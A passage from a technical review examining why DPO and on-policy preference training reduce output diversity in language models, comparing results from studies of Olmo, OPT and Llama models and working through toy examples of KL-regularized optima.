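| 0.5 | 12.4 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 99.3% |

At β = 0.1 the target is almost identical to the filtered model, so the trained policy is far narrower than its target. The restriction on the policy doesn't make this unavoidable. Under the same restriction, Dymetman found a policy whose total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.37, against about 0.67 for the collapsed one. (This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal.)

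Policies that could represent the target also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced this collapse, so the path taken during training caused it. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not have caused either collapse. It is uncertain how far the argument applies to large language models, because they can represent far more distributions than this toy policy.

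DPO drops both PPO's sampling loop and its reverse KL objective, so a model that can't represent the optimum the two methods share may learn a different approximation to it under each. If DPO preserves more diversity than PPO, the comparison alone can't show whether the sampling or the reverse KL objective is responsible. Online DPO, which samples from the current model but keeps DPO's pairwise loss, can help separate the two effects.

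## Do DPO-trained models lose as much diversity as models trained on-policy?

DPO-trained models usually lose at least as much diversity as models trained on-policy, judging by average results from four groups of researchers who measured both. A substantial loss of diversity therefore doesn't require sampling from the current model. The measurements are much weaker evidence on how the two methods compare at equal strength, because no study clearly matches the starting model, the reward and β all at once.

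### PPO and DPO from one SFT model

RLHFlow, a project that publishes recipes for RLHF, trained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of open datasets and released the resulting SFT model. Several preference-trained models were built from it. Yang and colleagues sampled stories from the base model, the SFT model, and models trained with DPO and PPO, and compared their branching factors.

| | Branching factor | Entropy per token |
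|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 | 1.40 |
| SFT | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 2.19 | 0.78 |

The PPO figure is from the first author's thesis, Yang (2026), *Beyond Surface Alignment*; the text of the article prints 2.17 for both methods.

DPO lowered the SFT model's branching factor by 8% and PPO lowered it by 7%. Both reductions are much smaller than the 42% that SFT removed, but they compound with length, because the effective number of responses is the branching factor raised to the power of the response's length. For 100-token stories, DPO cuts that number by a factor of about 2,900 and PPO by about 1,150.

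If on-policy sampling itself reduced diversity much further, PPO's diversity should have ended well below DPO's. It ended 0.02 higher, but that gap is too small to rank the two methods, since Yang and colleagues found sampling variation of about 0.01 in a different experiment.

Iterative DPO, which collects new pairs from the updated model between rounds, lost less diversity than standard DPO or PPO. Yang suggests that this is because its training is "more online". Both versions of the study call DPO and PPO "offline", which is wrong for PPO. PPO is more online than iterative DPO, yet it lost about as much diversity as standard DPO, which doesn't fit Yang's explanation.

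The target explanation predicts equal losses when two runs share a target, but it is doubtful that these two did. OpenRLHF, an open-source project for RLHF software, released a PPO model trained from a copy of this SFT model, and it is probably the PPO model in the comparison. Its description lists the learning rates and batch sizes but not the KL coefficient. The run also normalized its rewards, which changes their scale, so even the same β as in DPO would have given a different target. The reward model for that run, OpenRLHF's *Llama 3 8b rm mixture*, was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and the two methods share a reward only if the DPO run used the same pairs.

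The PPO run changed the model substantially, so PPO's small loss of diversity is not simply the result of ineffective training. The run sampled one response to each of up to 100,000 prompts, and the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 5.6 to 20.5.

Response length may also affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues show that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, because each new token narrows what can follow. A method that lengthens stories can therefore lower the average branching factor even if it leaves the choices at each position unchanged.

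### A larger gap on older models

In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) compared more methods on two small OPT models. They first trained each model on the preferred responses from a dataset of dialogues, then applied PPO, DPO or another offline method. PPO and DPO both used β = 0.1. The diversity scores below are mean embedding distances multiplied by 100. A lower sampling temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

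| | Diversity at temperature 1.0 | Diversity at temperature 0.6 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.6 | 40.4 | 75 |
| PPO | 51.2 | 38.1 | 80 |
| DPO | 35.3 | 25.8 | 176 |
| IPO | 32.1 | 29.9 | 248 |
| CPO | 55.9 | 41.7 | 278 |
| SLiC | 55.4 | 40.5 | 270 |

At temperature 1.0, DPO lost 35% of the SFT model's diversity and PPO lost 6%. One would expect the opposite if on-policy sampling were the main cause of collapse.

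PPO may simply have changed the model less. Its answers stayed about as long as the SFT model's, while DPO's more than doubled in length, and Kwon and colleagues count DPO among the best methods by win rate on this task. They also list a sigmoid transform among the settings of PPO's reward model. If PPO maximised the transformed reward, its target distribution was much broader than DPO's despite the equal β. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1.5 and −1.5, people prefer the better one 95% of the time. At β = 0.1, this gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e^30, or about 10^13. The transform shrinks the gap to 0.64, which multiplies the odds by only about 570.

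The PPO result also differs sharply from that of Kirk and colleagues, whose PPO run on a larger OPT model reduced the embedding distance between summaries by 87%. PPO can evidently preserve diversity or remove most of it, depending on the task and settings, so a single comparison with DPO is a poor guide to on-policy training in general.

IPO, CPO and SLiC train on the same stored pairs as DPO but with different losses. IPO keeps the reference model and lost more diversity than DPO at temperature 1.0. CPO and SLiC use no reference model and kept all of the SFT model's diversity. Offline training on preference pairs therefore doesn't reduce diversity by itself; the loss function matters too. CPO and SLiC also produced the longest answers, so length alone cannot explain why DPO's answers were so similar. Some of SLiC's variety may be worthless, however, since Kwon and colleagues mark one of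 its sample answers as degenerate text.

### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature can change how large a diversity loss appears. Suppose an SFT model chooses equally between two openings and preference training makes the split 80/20. At temperature 1.0, the probability that two responses open differently falls from 0.50 to 0.32, a loss of 36%. At temperature 0.6, the trained model's split becomes 91/9 and the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.16, a loss of 67%. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the SFT model's equal split, so it exaggerates the difference between the models.

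In Kwon and colleagues' data, this effect was small for DPO, which lost 35% of the SFT model's diversity at temperature 1.0 and 36% at 0.6. But IPO was more diverse than DPO at 0.6, tied with it at 0.8, and less diverse at 1.0, so a ranking of methods at one temperature may not hold at another.

Raising the temperature did not restore the lost diversity either. At a temperature of 1.5, the DPO model's diversity score rose to 50.8, still below the SFT model's score at 1.0, while its win rate against the reference answers fell from 52% to 21%.

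### DPO and on-policy training in sequence

Most developers who release intermediate models apply DPO first and on-policy reinforcement learning afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues followed two such sequences in Olmo 3 7B, drawing 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The Think line was trained on reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think SFT model and was trained on examples from more varied sources. Both lines then went through DPO, followed by a version of GRPO with automatically checked rewards.

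The table gives the share of the base model's mean embedding distance that remained after each stage.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After on-policy training | 38% | 34% |

DPO reduced diversity by 4 percentage points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line, or by 11% and 37% relative to the SFT models, the proper baseline. On-policy training then increased diversity by 12% in the Think line and reduced it by 13% in the Instruct line. In both lines, diversity fell more during DPO, the offline stage, than during on-policy training.

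These averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO removed about two-thirds of the SFT model's diversity on two news summarisation datasets and on a test of predicting program output. It removed 18% on story prompts and 5% on a set of difficult user requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO instead raised the embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and on-policy training then cut it to 0.078.

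The Think line's low starting diversity explains only part of DPO's small effect there. If DPO had removed 37% of the diversity, as it did in the Instruct line, diversity would have fallen by 14 points instead of 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a collapsed model the preferred and rejected responses both lie near the most likely answer, so the gradients are small. But DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, and the two responses in a pair don't become more alike when the model is less diverse.

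The two lines also used different data, with about 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct. The Instruct data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in diversity loss between the lines mostly to the SFT models. Confirming this would require training both SFT models on the same pairs.

Comparing successive stages also means that each method starts from a different model. On-policy training came after DPO had already removed much of the diversity there was to lose, so its small effect might be partly due to its coming last. Reversing the order would test this, but neither line includes such a run.

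The rewards differ too, because a checker gives all correct answers the same reward, whereas preference rewards are seldom equal. Under the target explanation, DPO on preferences should therefore reduce diversity more than on-policy training on checked answers, regardless of which method samples from the model. The Olmo 3 results fit that prediction, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

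### On-policy training without DPO

Olmo 3 also includes six "RL-Zero" models, which were trained on-policy from the base model without SFT or DPO. On average they kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance. This appears to be strong evidence against the on-policy explanation, since these models learned only from their own samples.

However, the runs used no KL penalty, so they had no KL-regularized optimum in common with DPO, and any distribution that gives only correct answers would have earned the maximum reward. The missing penalty makes the preserved diversity more surprising under the on-policy explanation, because nothing in the objective opposed the feedback loop.

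But training may not have gone far enough to test that loop, since a model that has changed little on a task will keep most of its diversity there. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. Their stories beat the base model's about half the time, as expected, because the rewards had nothing to do with stories.

The average also combines losses with gains. The RL-Zero model trained to follow precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity overall, but its embedding distance fell from 0.319 to 0.176 on Alpaca, a set of general requests, and rose from 0.239 to 0.491 on the program-output test. More variety on that test is of little benefit, because each program has only one correct output.

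Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the KL penalty may help models recover diversity that SFT and DPO suppressed. But all their on-policy runs lacked the penalty, so they had no on-policy runs with it for comparison. The recovery in the Think line could equally come from the checked rewards or from further training on new prompts.

### Why studies of OLMo 2 disagree

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied story writing in two earlier models from the same family, the 7B versions of OLMo and OLMo 2. They took 53 prompts from an online writing forum, each with 50 human-written stories, and generated 50 stories per prompt from the model at each training stage. They concluded that DPO had the largest effect on diversity. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the final on-policy stage in OLMo 2, had little effect. As in Olmo 3, that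 stage came after DPO and its rewards did not concern stories.

Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about SFT and DPO in the same 7B OLMo 2 model, also on a story task. They attribute a 42.3% fall in the branching factor to SFT and a 20.5% fall to DPO. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, with a fall of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Model size may matter, but it doesn't explain why the two studies differ at 7B.

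Much of it probably comes from the measures. Peeperkorn and colleagues rely mainly on Recall and MAUVE, which compare generated stories with human ones across all the prompts together. Recall works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns every story into a point.
2. Each generated story gets a sphere that reaches to its third-nearest generated neighbour.
3. Recall is the share of human stories that lie inside at least one sphere.

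Recall falls when generated stories bunch together, because the spheres shrink, but it also falls when the stories stay varied and move away from human writing. MAUVE, which compares the overall distributions of generated and human text, can also fall for either reason. The steep drop at DPO could therefore be partly due to a change of style. Peeperkorn and colleagues' measures of variety within each prompt, including the Vendi score, fell with each stage, and the drop at DPO stands out less.

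The prompts differed too. Yang and colleagues used a chat template, the fixed format that marks the user's and the model's turns, for trained models but not for base models. Their figure for SFT therefore includes the effect of switching to the template. Peeperkorn and colleagues measured that effect separately by giving finished models the same request with and without the template, and the template usually lowered diversity further. It affects the comparison between SFT and DPO models less, because both use it.

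Peeperkorn and colleagues also began each story with the first 20 tokens of a human story, because base models often failed to write a story without them. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between base and trained models is widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor can fall from 12 to 1.2. Supplying the opening removes that part of the loss. The openings also added variety that did not come from the model, because each of the 50 samples had a different one. If SFT mainly teaches a model to begin in a standard way, this design will make SFT look less damaging than it is.

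The two studies therefore differ mainly in how much diversity was lost during SFT. In both, diversity fell further during DPO, and this further loss is the one relevant to what causes collapse in preference training.

### Did DPO only remove wrong answers?

Part of the diversity loss in Olmo 3 came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. On six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues counted only the drop in embedding distance that remained among correct answers as genuine narrowing.

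That part was 83% for precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and less than 10% on HumanEval (another programming set). On most of these tasks, the finished models' correct answers were nearly interchangeable, with an effective number between 1.3 and 1.6.

The narrowing made voting among a model's answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but the finished Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had less room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems: an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for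 the Think model.

Comparing only correct answers may understate the genuine narrowing. A problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solves fewer problems, presumably the easier ones. If easy problems have less varied solutions, the base model's diversity among correct answers will look too low.

The HumanEval result also depends on how diversity is measured. Embedding distance showed almost no genuine narrowing. But when programs were compared by structure, correct Think solutions had a distance of 0.53 on HumanEval, compared with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that the Think model's programs are more uniform, though part of the gap may come from the two benchmarks having different problems.

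This split covers all the training from the base model to the finished one, so it does not show how much of DPO's own effect is genuine. The accuracy figures for the Instruct line help answer that.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra: accuracy | 56.2% | 51.4% | 70.8% |
| Algebra: embedding distance | 0.132 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Geometry: accuracy | 26.5% | 23.0% | 42.6% |
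| Geometry: embedding distance | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| TruthfulQA: accuracy | 9.4% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| TruthfulQA: embedding distance | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

On all three tasks, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, DPO cut diversity roughly in half while accuracy fell slightly. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also fell, from 61% to 55% in geometry. Removing wrong answers cannot explain these losses, so DPO must have made the correct answers more alike, the wrong answers more alike, or both.

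On-policy training had nearly the opposite effect on geometry, where accuracy almost doubled and diversity hardly changed. Diversity loss is therefore a poor indicator of how much a model has learned. Comparing DPO and on-policy training at equal reward or accuracy could give very different results from comparing models at the end of each training stage.

For stories and contested questions, no checker can separate good variety from bad. Karouzos and colleagues instead had a language model judge the stories, and it preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Readers might accept some loss of variety in exchange for better stories. That result is relevant to whether collapse is harmful, but not to what causes it.

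### What embedding measures miss

Most of these results rely on embeddings, which capture only part of what people mean by similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings. Using the same embedding model to match the responses sentence by sentence raised this to 0.61. The correlation with the form ratings, which depended on features such as lists and length, was only 0.14 and not statistically significant.

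Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are similar whatever they say about it. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, two responses had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5. A fall in embedding distance can therefore overstate how far the content has converged.

A second measure in the Olmo 3 study suggests that this concern applies to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether sentences from different answers imply or contradict each other. A score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and higher values mean they tend to conflict. Across the 12 non-programming tasks, DPO lowered the Instruct line's average embedding distance by 36% but this score by only 4%, from 0.93 to 0.89. In the Think line, the score rose slightly. DPO may therefore have made answers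 more similar in topic and phrasing than in what they assert.

The logical score is flawed too, because its classifier compares sentences in matching positions. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated. The true loss of diversity in meaning under DPO probably lies between the two figures.

Qiu and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an earlier set of models from the same developers, through each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Their wording also became more similar, while their use of headings and their stock openings and closings grew further apart. The convergence again came mostly at the DPO stage. These distances show that DPO moved both models towards similar content, which shared preferences would produce, but they don't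 measure how much diversity each model lost. Two models can grow more alike while each remains varied, or stay far apart while each collapses onto different answers.

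## What changes when DPO is trained on the model's own samples?

PPO and DPO differ in their losses and often in their rewards and data, so a difference in diversity between them is hard to attribute to sampling. A cleaner experiment keeps the DPO loss and changes only where the training responses come from. Standard DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, while iterative DPO samples new responses in rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative recipe in which developers fit a preference model to stored pairs, use it to label new responses from the current model, and apply DPO to the new pairs. Online DPO samples new responses at every training step.

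In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these procedures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. A copy of the model, the generator, wrote the training responses and received the latest weights every s steps. In offline DPO the generator never changes (s = ∞), and in online DPO it is updated every step (s = 1). They called the values in between "semi-online". They also ran GRPO with a single update per batch, so it always trained on fresh samples.

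In the mathematics runs, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response, each chosen at random. In separate chat runs, a reward model scored several responses to each user request, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of math problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the trained model's answers over a baseline's, corrected for length.

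| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500. Updating the generator every 100 steps closed the gap, so the samples had to be recent but did not have to come from the current model.

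### Entropy on stale responses

Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked token entropy on the training responses. On mathematics tasks, it fell sharply under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, but not under offline DPO. At first sight, this is what the on-policy explanation predicts.

However, the measurement cannsupport that conclusion, because the original model wrote all the training responses in the offline run. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that offline DPO may also have reduced entropy without the measurement showing it. If they recorded the original model's entropy as it generated the responses, the offline curve would have stayed flat however the trained model changed. If they recorded the trained model's entropy on those responses, they would still have missed any change in which responses it gives.

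For example, suppose the original model begins half its responses with a stock opening, and its entropy averages 0.2 per token after a stock opening and 1.0 after any other. The overall average is 0.6. If training raises the share of stock openings to 90% and changes nothing else, the average over the trained model's own responses falls to 0.28, while the average over the original model's responses stays at about 0.6.

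Drawing new samples from each checkpoint fixes this problem. Studies that did so found that offline DPO reduces diversity, by more than a third in both Kwon and colleagues' models and the Instruct line of Olmo 3. The flat curve is therefore not evidence that offline DPO preserved diversity here.

The online runs also became more accurate, so entropy probably fell partly because the models gave fewer wrong answers. The online models may also have come closer to the target than the offline model did. Testing this would require comparing fresh samples from the online and offline models at the same accuracy.

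### A moving reference model

The mathematics runs differed in their penalty for departing from the original model as well as in the freshness of their samples. Offline DPO kept the original reference model, while semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model together with the generator. When both update at every step, the reference model is always identical to the model in training, so the margin is zero before each update and nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. GRPO kept the original reference model but used β = 0.001, compared with 0.1 for DPO. So all the runs in which entropy collapsed had either a weak penalty for departing from the original model or no lasting penalty.

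Replacing the reference model also changes the target. Suppose that DPO reaches its optimum in each round and that the next round uses this optimum as its reference model. After k rounds, the result is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β),

which is the target for a single round with a penalty of β/k. With a 60/40 preference and β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response rise from 58 to 1 after one round to about 3,300 to 1 after two.

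*DIVE* (2025), which proposes a more diverse form of iterative training, argues that diversity loss accumulates over the rounds. The formula gives one reason to expect this, but only when the reference model changes between rounds. Yang and colleagues, however, found that iterative DPO reduced diversity less than standard DPO did.

The moving reference model can't fully explain the results in mathematics, because sharpening a target with right-or-wrong rewards doesn't change the relative probabilities of correct answers. Entropy also tended to collapse in online DPO runs that kept the original reference model. In those runs, though, responses often shrank to a few tokens and accuracy fell.

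The chat runs allow a cleaner comparison because every version of DPO used the original reference model, the same learning rate and β = 0.01. Entropy fell less under online DPO in chat than in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the gradual improvement on chat tasks and the use of a reward model may be responsible. Under the target explanation, we would expect more narrowing among good answers in chat, because reward-model scores rarely tie and β was ten times smaller than in mathematics. Entropy may have fallen less in chat because those runs stopped well short of their target, or because much of the fall in mathematics came from the loss of wrong answers.

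### Why online DPO and GRPO behave alike

Models trained with GRPO and with online DPO both lost entropy in mathematics, although the two methods use different losses. Policy gradients are therefore not necessary for this kind of collapse. Combining the two losses did not substantially change reward or entropy.

A small example shows why the two methods might behave alike. The earlier model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%, with a separate logit for each. A DPO step raises the preferred answer's logit and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. If the pairs come from the current model, A is the preferred answer in 75% of them and B in 25%, so A's logit rises three times as fast as B's. As A becomes more common, its share of the preferred answers also grows.

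The average policy-gradient update changes the three logits in the same proportions as the average DPO update. Both methods therefore follow the same path, apart from the effect of DPO's weighting factor σ(−β · margin), which is nearly constant when β is small. Once the wrong answer's share falls to 1%, A is again about 10 times as likely as B, compared with 3 times under the target.

Offline DPO also makes the model's answers less diverse in this example. If the original model generates all the pairs, A is the preferred answer in 75% of them throughout training. When the wrong answer's share reaches 1%, A is about 8 times as likely as B. Most of the diversity loss beyond the target therefore comes from how often each answer appears in the original data, and the feedback loop adds the rest. If A and B were the preferred answer equally often, the ratio of A to B would stay at 3.

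Real language models don't have a separate logit for each answer, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in practice. But the example weakens a central assumption of the comparison between DPO and PPO, because offline pairs can carry the reference model's tendencies into training even though the model being trained never learns from new samples of its own.

### Diversity at similar reward

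In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, an earlier paper from the same group, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured diversity on fresh samples. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. An output earned a reward of 1 if it followed the required format and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of valid and invalid outputs, and with SFT on valid outputs alone, using offline and online versions of each method.

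They then sampled 10,000 outputs from each model. They measured diversity as the number of distinct names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

| | Diversity | Valid outputs | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.1% | 45.5% | – |
| Offline SFT | 17.4% | 99.58% | 500 |
| Online SFT | 17.1% | 99.54% | 400 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.25% | 50 |
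| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 400 |

Online DPO ended with less than half the diversity of offline DPO, although a separate reward model gave their outputs similar scores (0.139 and 0.142). This is the most direct evidence here that sampling from the current model makes DPO less diverse.

Its main weakness is that the two DPO runs differed in length. Lanchantin and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its reward, which meant 50 steps for offline DPO and 400 for online DPO. Offline DPO might have lost as much diversity by step 400. The two SFT runs had similar lengths and ended with almost the same diversity, so fresh samples made little difference when the model only imitated valid outputs. In the example with answers A and B, online SFT would follow the same path as online DPO, so the feedback loop should have reduced its diversity too. It didn't, which suggests that the model could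 learn the format without favouring particular names.

Comparing the two models at equal reward is also a weak control when nearly every output is valid. Offline DPO produced about 75 invalid outputs in 10,000 and online DPO about one, so online training had pushed the model much further. The task used a single prompt, and there are no KL figures to show how far either model had moved from the original.

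The original model's score can't be compared with the others because fewer than half of its outputs were valid. A smaller sample contains fewer repeats, which raises the share of distinct values. The table therefore can't show whether offline DPO reduced diversity, or by how much.

A second task from the same paper gives some support to the target explanation. The model had to list five words for a story with a given title. The original model wrote 100 lists for each training title, and a reward model scored them. DPO trained on the best and worst lists for each title, while SFT trained on only the best. Neither method drew new samples during training.

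Across 16 lists for a new title, the number of distinct words fell from 47.8 to 31.1 after DPO and to 22.8 after SFT, although DPO and SFT reached almost the same reward. SFT on the best of 100 samples imitates best-of-N sampling, which approximates the KL-regularized optimum. Selecting responses by reward can therefore remove much of a model's variety without a feedback loop or a pairwise loss. The size of the SFT effect is less certain, because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and trained on the same small set of lists about 13 times.

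### Earlier comparisons of reward and KL

Before these studies, researchers had compared online and offline preference training mainly on response quality. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that iterative DPO achieved a higher reward than offline DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) separates the effects of on-policy sampling and the "negative gradient", the part of an update that makes rejected responses less likely. PPO has both, offline DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses has neither. In tasks that rewarded a particular response length, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and found better solutions when the best length was rare under the reference model, but the methods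 performed about equally well when that length was already common.

Tajwar and colleagues did not measure diversity, but their theory makes a prediction about it. They argue that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both favour responses that are already likely, so online DPO, which combines the two, should narrow a model quickly. For on-policy methods, they derive the effect of one gradient step on the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_target), when every response has its own logit. The step changes the log-probability of y by an amount proportional to

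π(y) · [log(π_target(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖π_target)],

plus a constant that is the same for every response. The corresponding change for the forward KL divergence, KL(π_target‖π), is proportional to π_target(y) − π(y).

Suppose the target gives two good responses 45% each and a bad one 10%, while the model gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. A reverse KL step raises the log-probability of the more common good response more than that of the rarer one (0.36 against 0.23, ignoring the learning rate and a constant shared by all responses). A forward KL step raises the rarer one more (0.35 against 0.15), because it is further from its target probability. Both methods would eventually reach the target in this simple setting, but a reverse KL run that stops early may be less balanced than its target.

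The argument is less complete for offline DPO. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for suitable data, a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses faster than imitation alone. They interpret this as a preference for the most likely responses, but a wider gap does not by itself mean less variety among good responses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, controlled for KL divergence more carefully. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO, on four preference datasets. A large preference model labelled every pair in place of human judges. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs, while the online runs used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh samples. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the online runs generally had higher win rates.

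Tang and colleagues tested whether greater variety in the training data explained the advantage of online training. They saved every response from an online run, shuffled them and trained a model offline on them. On most datasets this hardly improved on ordinary offline training, so variety did not explain the advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that semi-online DPO performs as well as online DPO. The benefit seems to come from training on responses close to what the model currently produces, which the feedback loop also requires.

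For IPO, changing the source of the responses also changes the optimum. With enough data, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y)/β), where p(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the model that generated the data. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 4 and 3. Against a weak generator whose responses all have a reward of 0, they win 98.2% and 95.3% of the time, so at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by only 1.3. If the generator improves until its responses all have a reward of 3, they win 73% and 50% of the time, and the factor is about 10. Online IPO can therefore narrow a model more than offline IPO because its optimum is sharper, even without a feedback loop. DPO's optimum does not depend on the generator if the assumptions of its derivation hold.

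Two models with the same KL divergence from the reference model can still differ in diversity. Suppose the reference model gives one response 10% of the time and spreads another 10% evenly over 1,000 other responses. A model that always gives the single response has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, and an effective number of responses of 1. A model that gives only the 1,000 responses, all equally often, has the same KL divergence but an effective number of responses of 1,000.

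## Does DPO reach the optimum it was derived from?

On ordinary preference data, the DPO loss does not single out the KL-regularized optimum. Many distributions fit the same labels equally well, and some are diverse while others have almost collapsed. Which one a training run reaches therefore depends on the optimizer, how the model generalizes from its training pairs, and when training stops.

### When the two optima coincide

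With unlimited labels, the minimizer of the DPO loss is the KL-regularized optimum for people's true rewards if

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model,
- the pairs cover every response that the reference model can give, and
- the model can represent the optimum.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail even when preferences are not circular. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, under this assumption, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Each preference has log-odds of 0.41, so A must beat C with log-odds of 0.81, or 69% of the time. If only 60% prefer A to C, no set of rewards fits, even though the majority preferences still give the ranking A, B, C. Wills and colleagues prove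 that a larger model cannot remove this error.

RLHF shares this failure, however. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting reward is finite and RLHF uses that reward. Both methods then have the same wrong target, so comparing their diversity is still fair.

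Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response in every pair the more likely one. This condition fails when the reference model makes the rejected response much more likely than the preferred one. In the earlier example of a hidden preference, the reference model produces A 99 times as often as B, and 60% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum still makes A 66 times as likely as B.

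But with unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest at the same 66 to 1. The optimum is therefore shared whether or not the condition holds, and the condition determines whether that optimum ranks the preferred response first. IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, has a similar property. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss can still rank the rejected response first if the reference model favours it strongly enough.

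Yang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck with the wrong ranking because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. The effect is small in this example. The margin starts at zero whichever response the reference model makes more likely, and A and B become equally likely at a margin of 4.6. By then, at β = 0.1, the gradient's weighting factor has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.39.

### One label per pair

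The requirement of unlimited labels is harder to dismiss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that preference datasets often have only one label, or a few, for each pair. With one label, the observed preference rate is 100%, and the Bradley–Terry model can match that only with an infinite reward gap. Every increase in the margin then lowers the DPO loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

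A larger β does not prevent this. Fisch and colleagues observe that β can slow the model's approach to the extreme solution but cannot change that solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses, A, B and C, and three labels: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to A at every β they tried.

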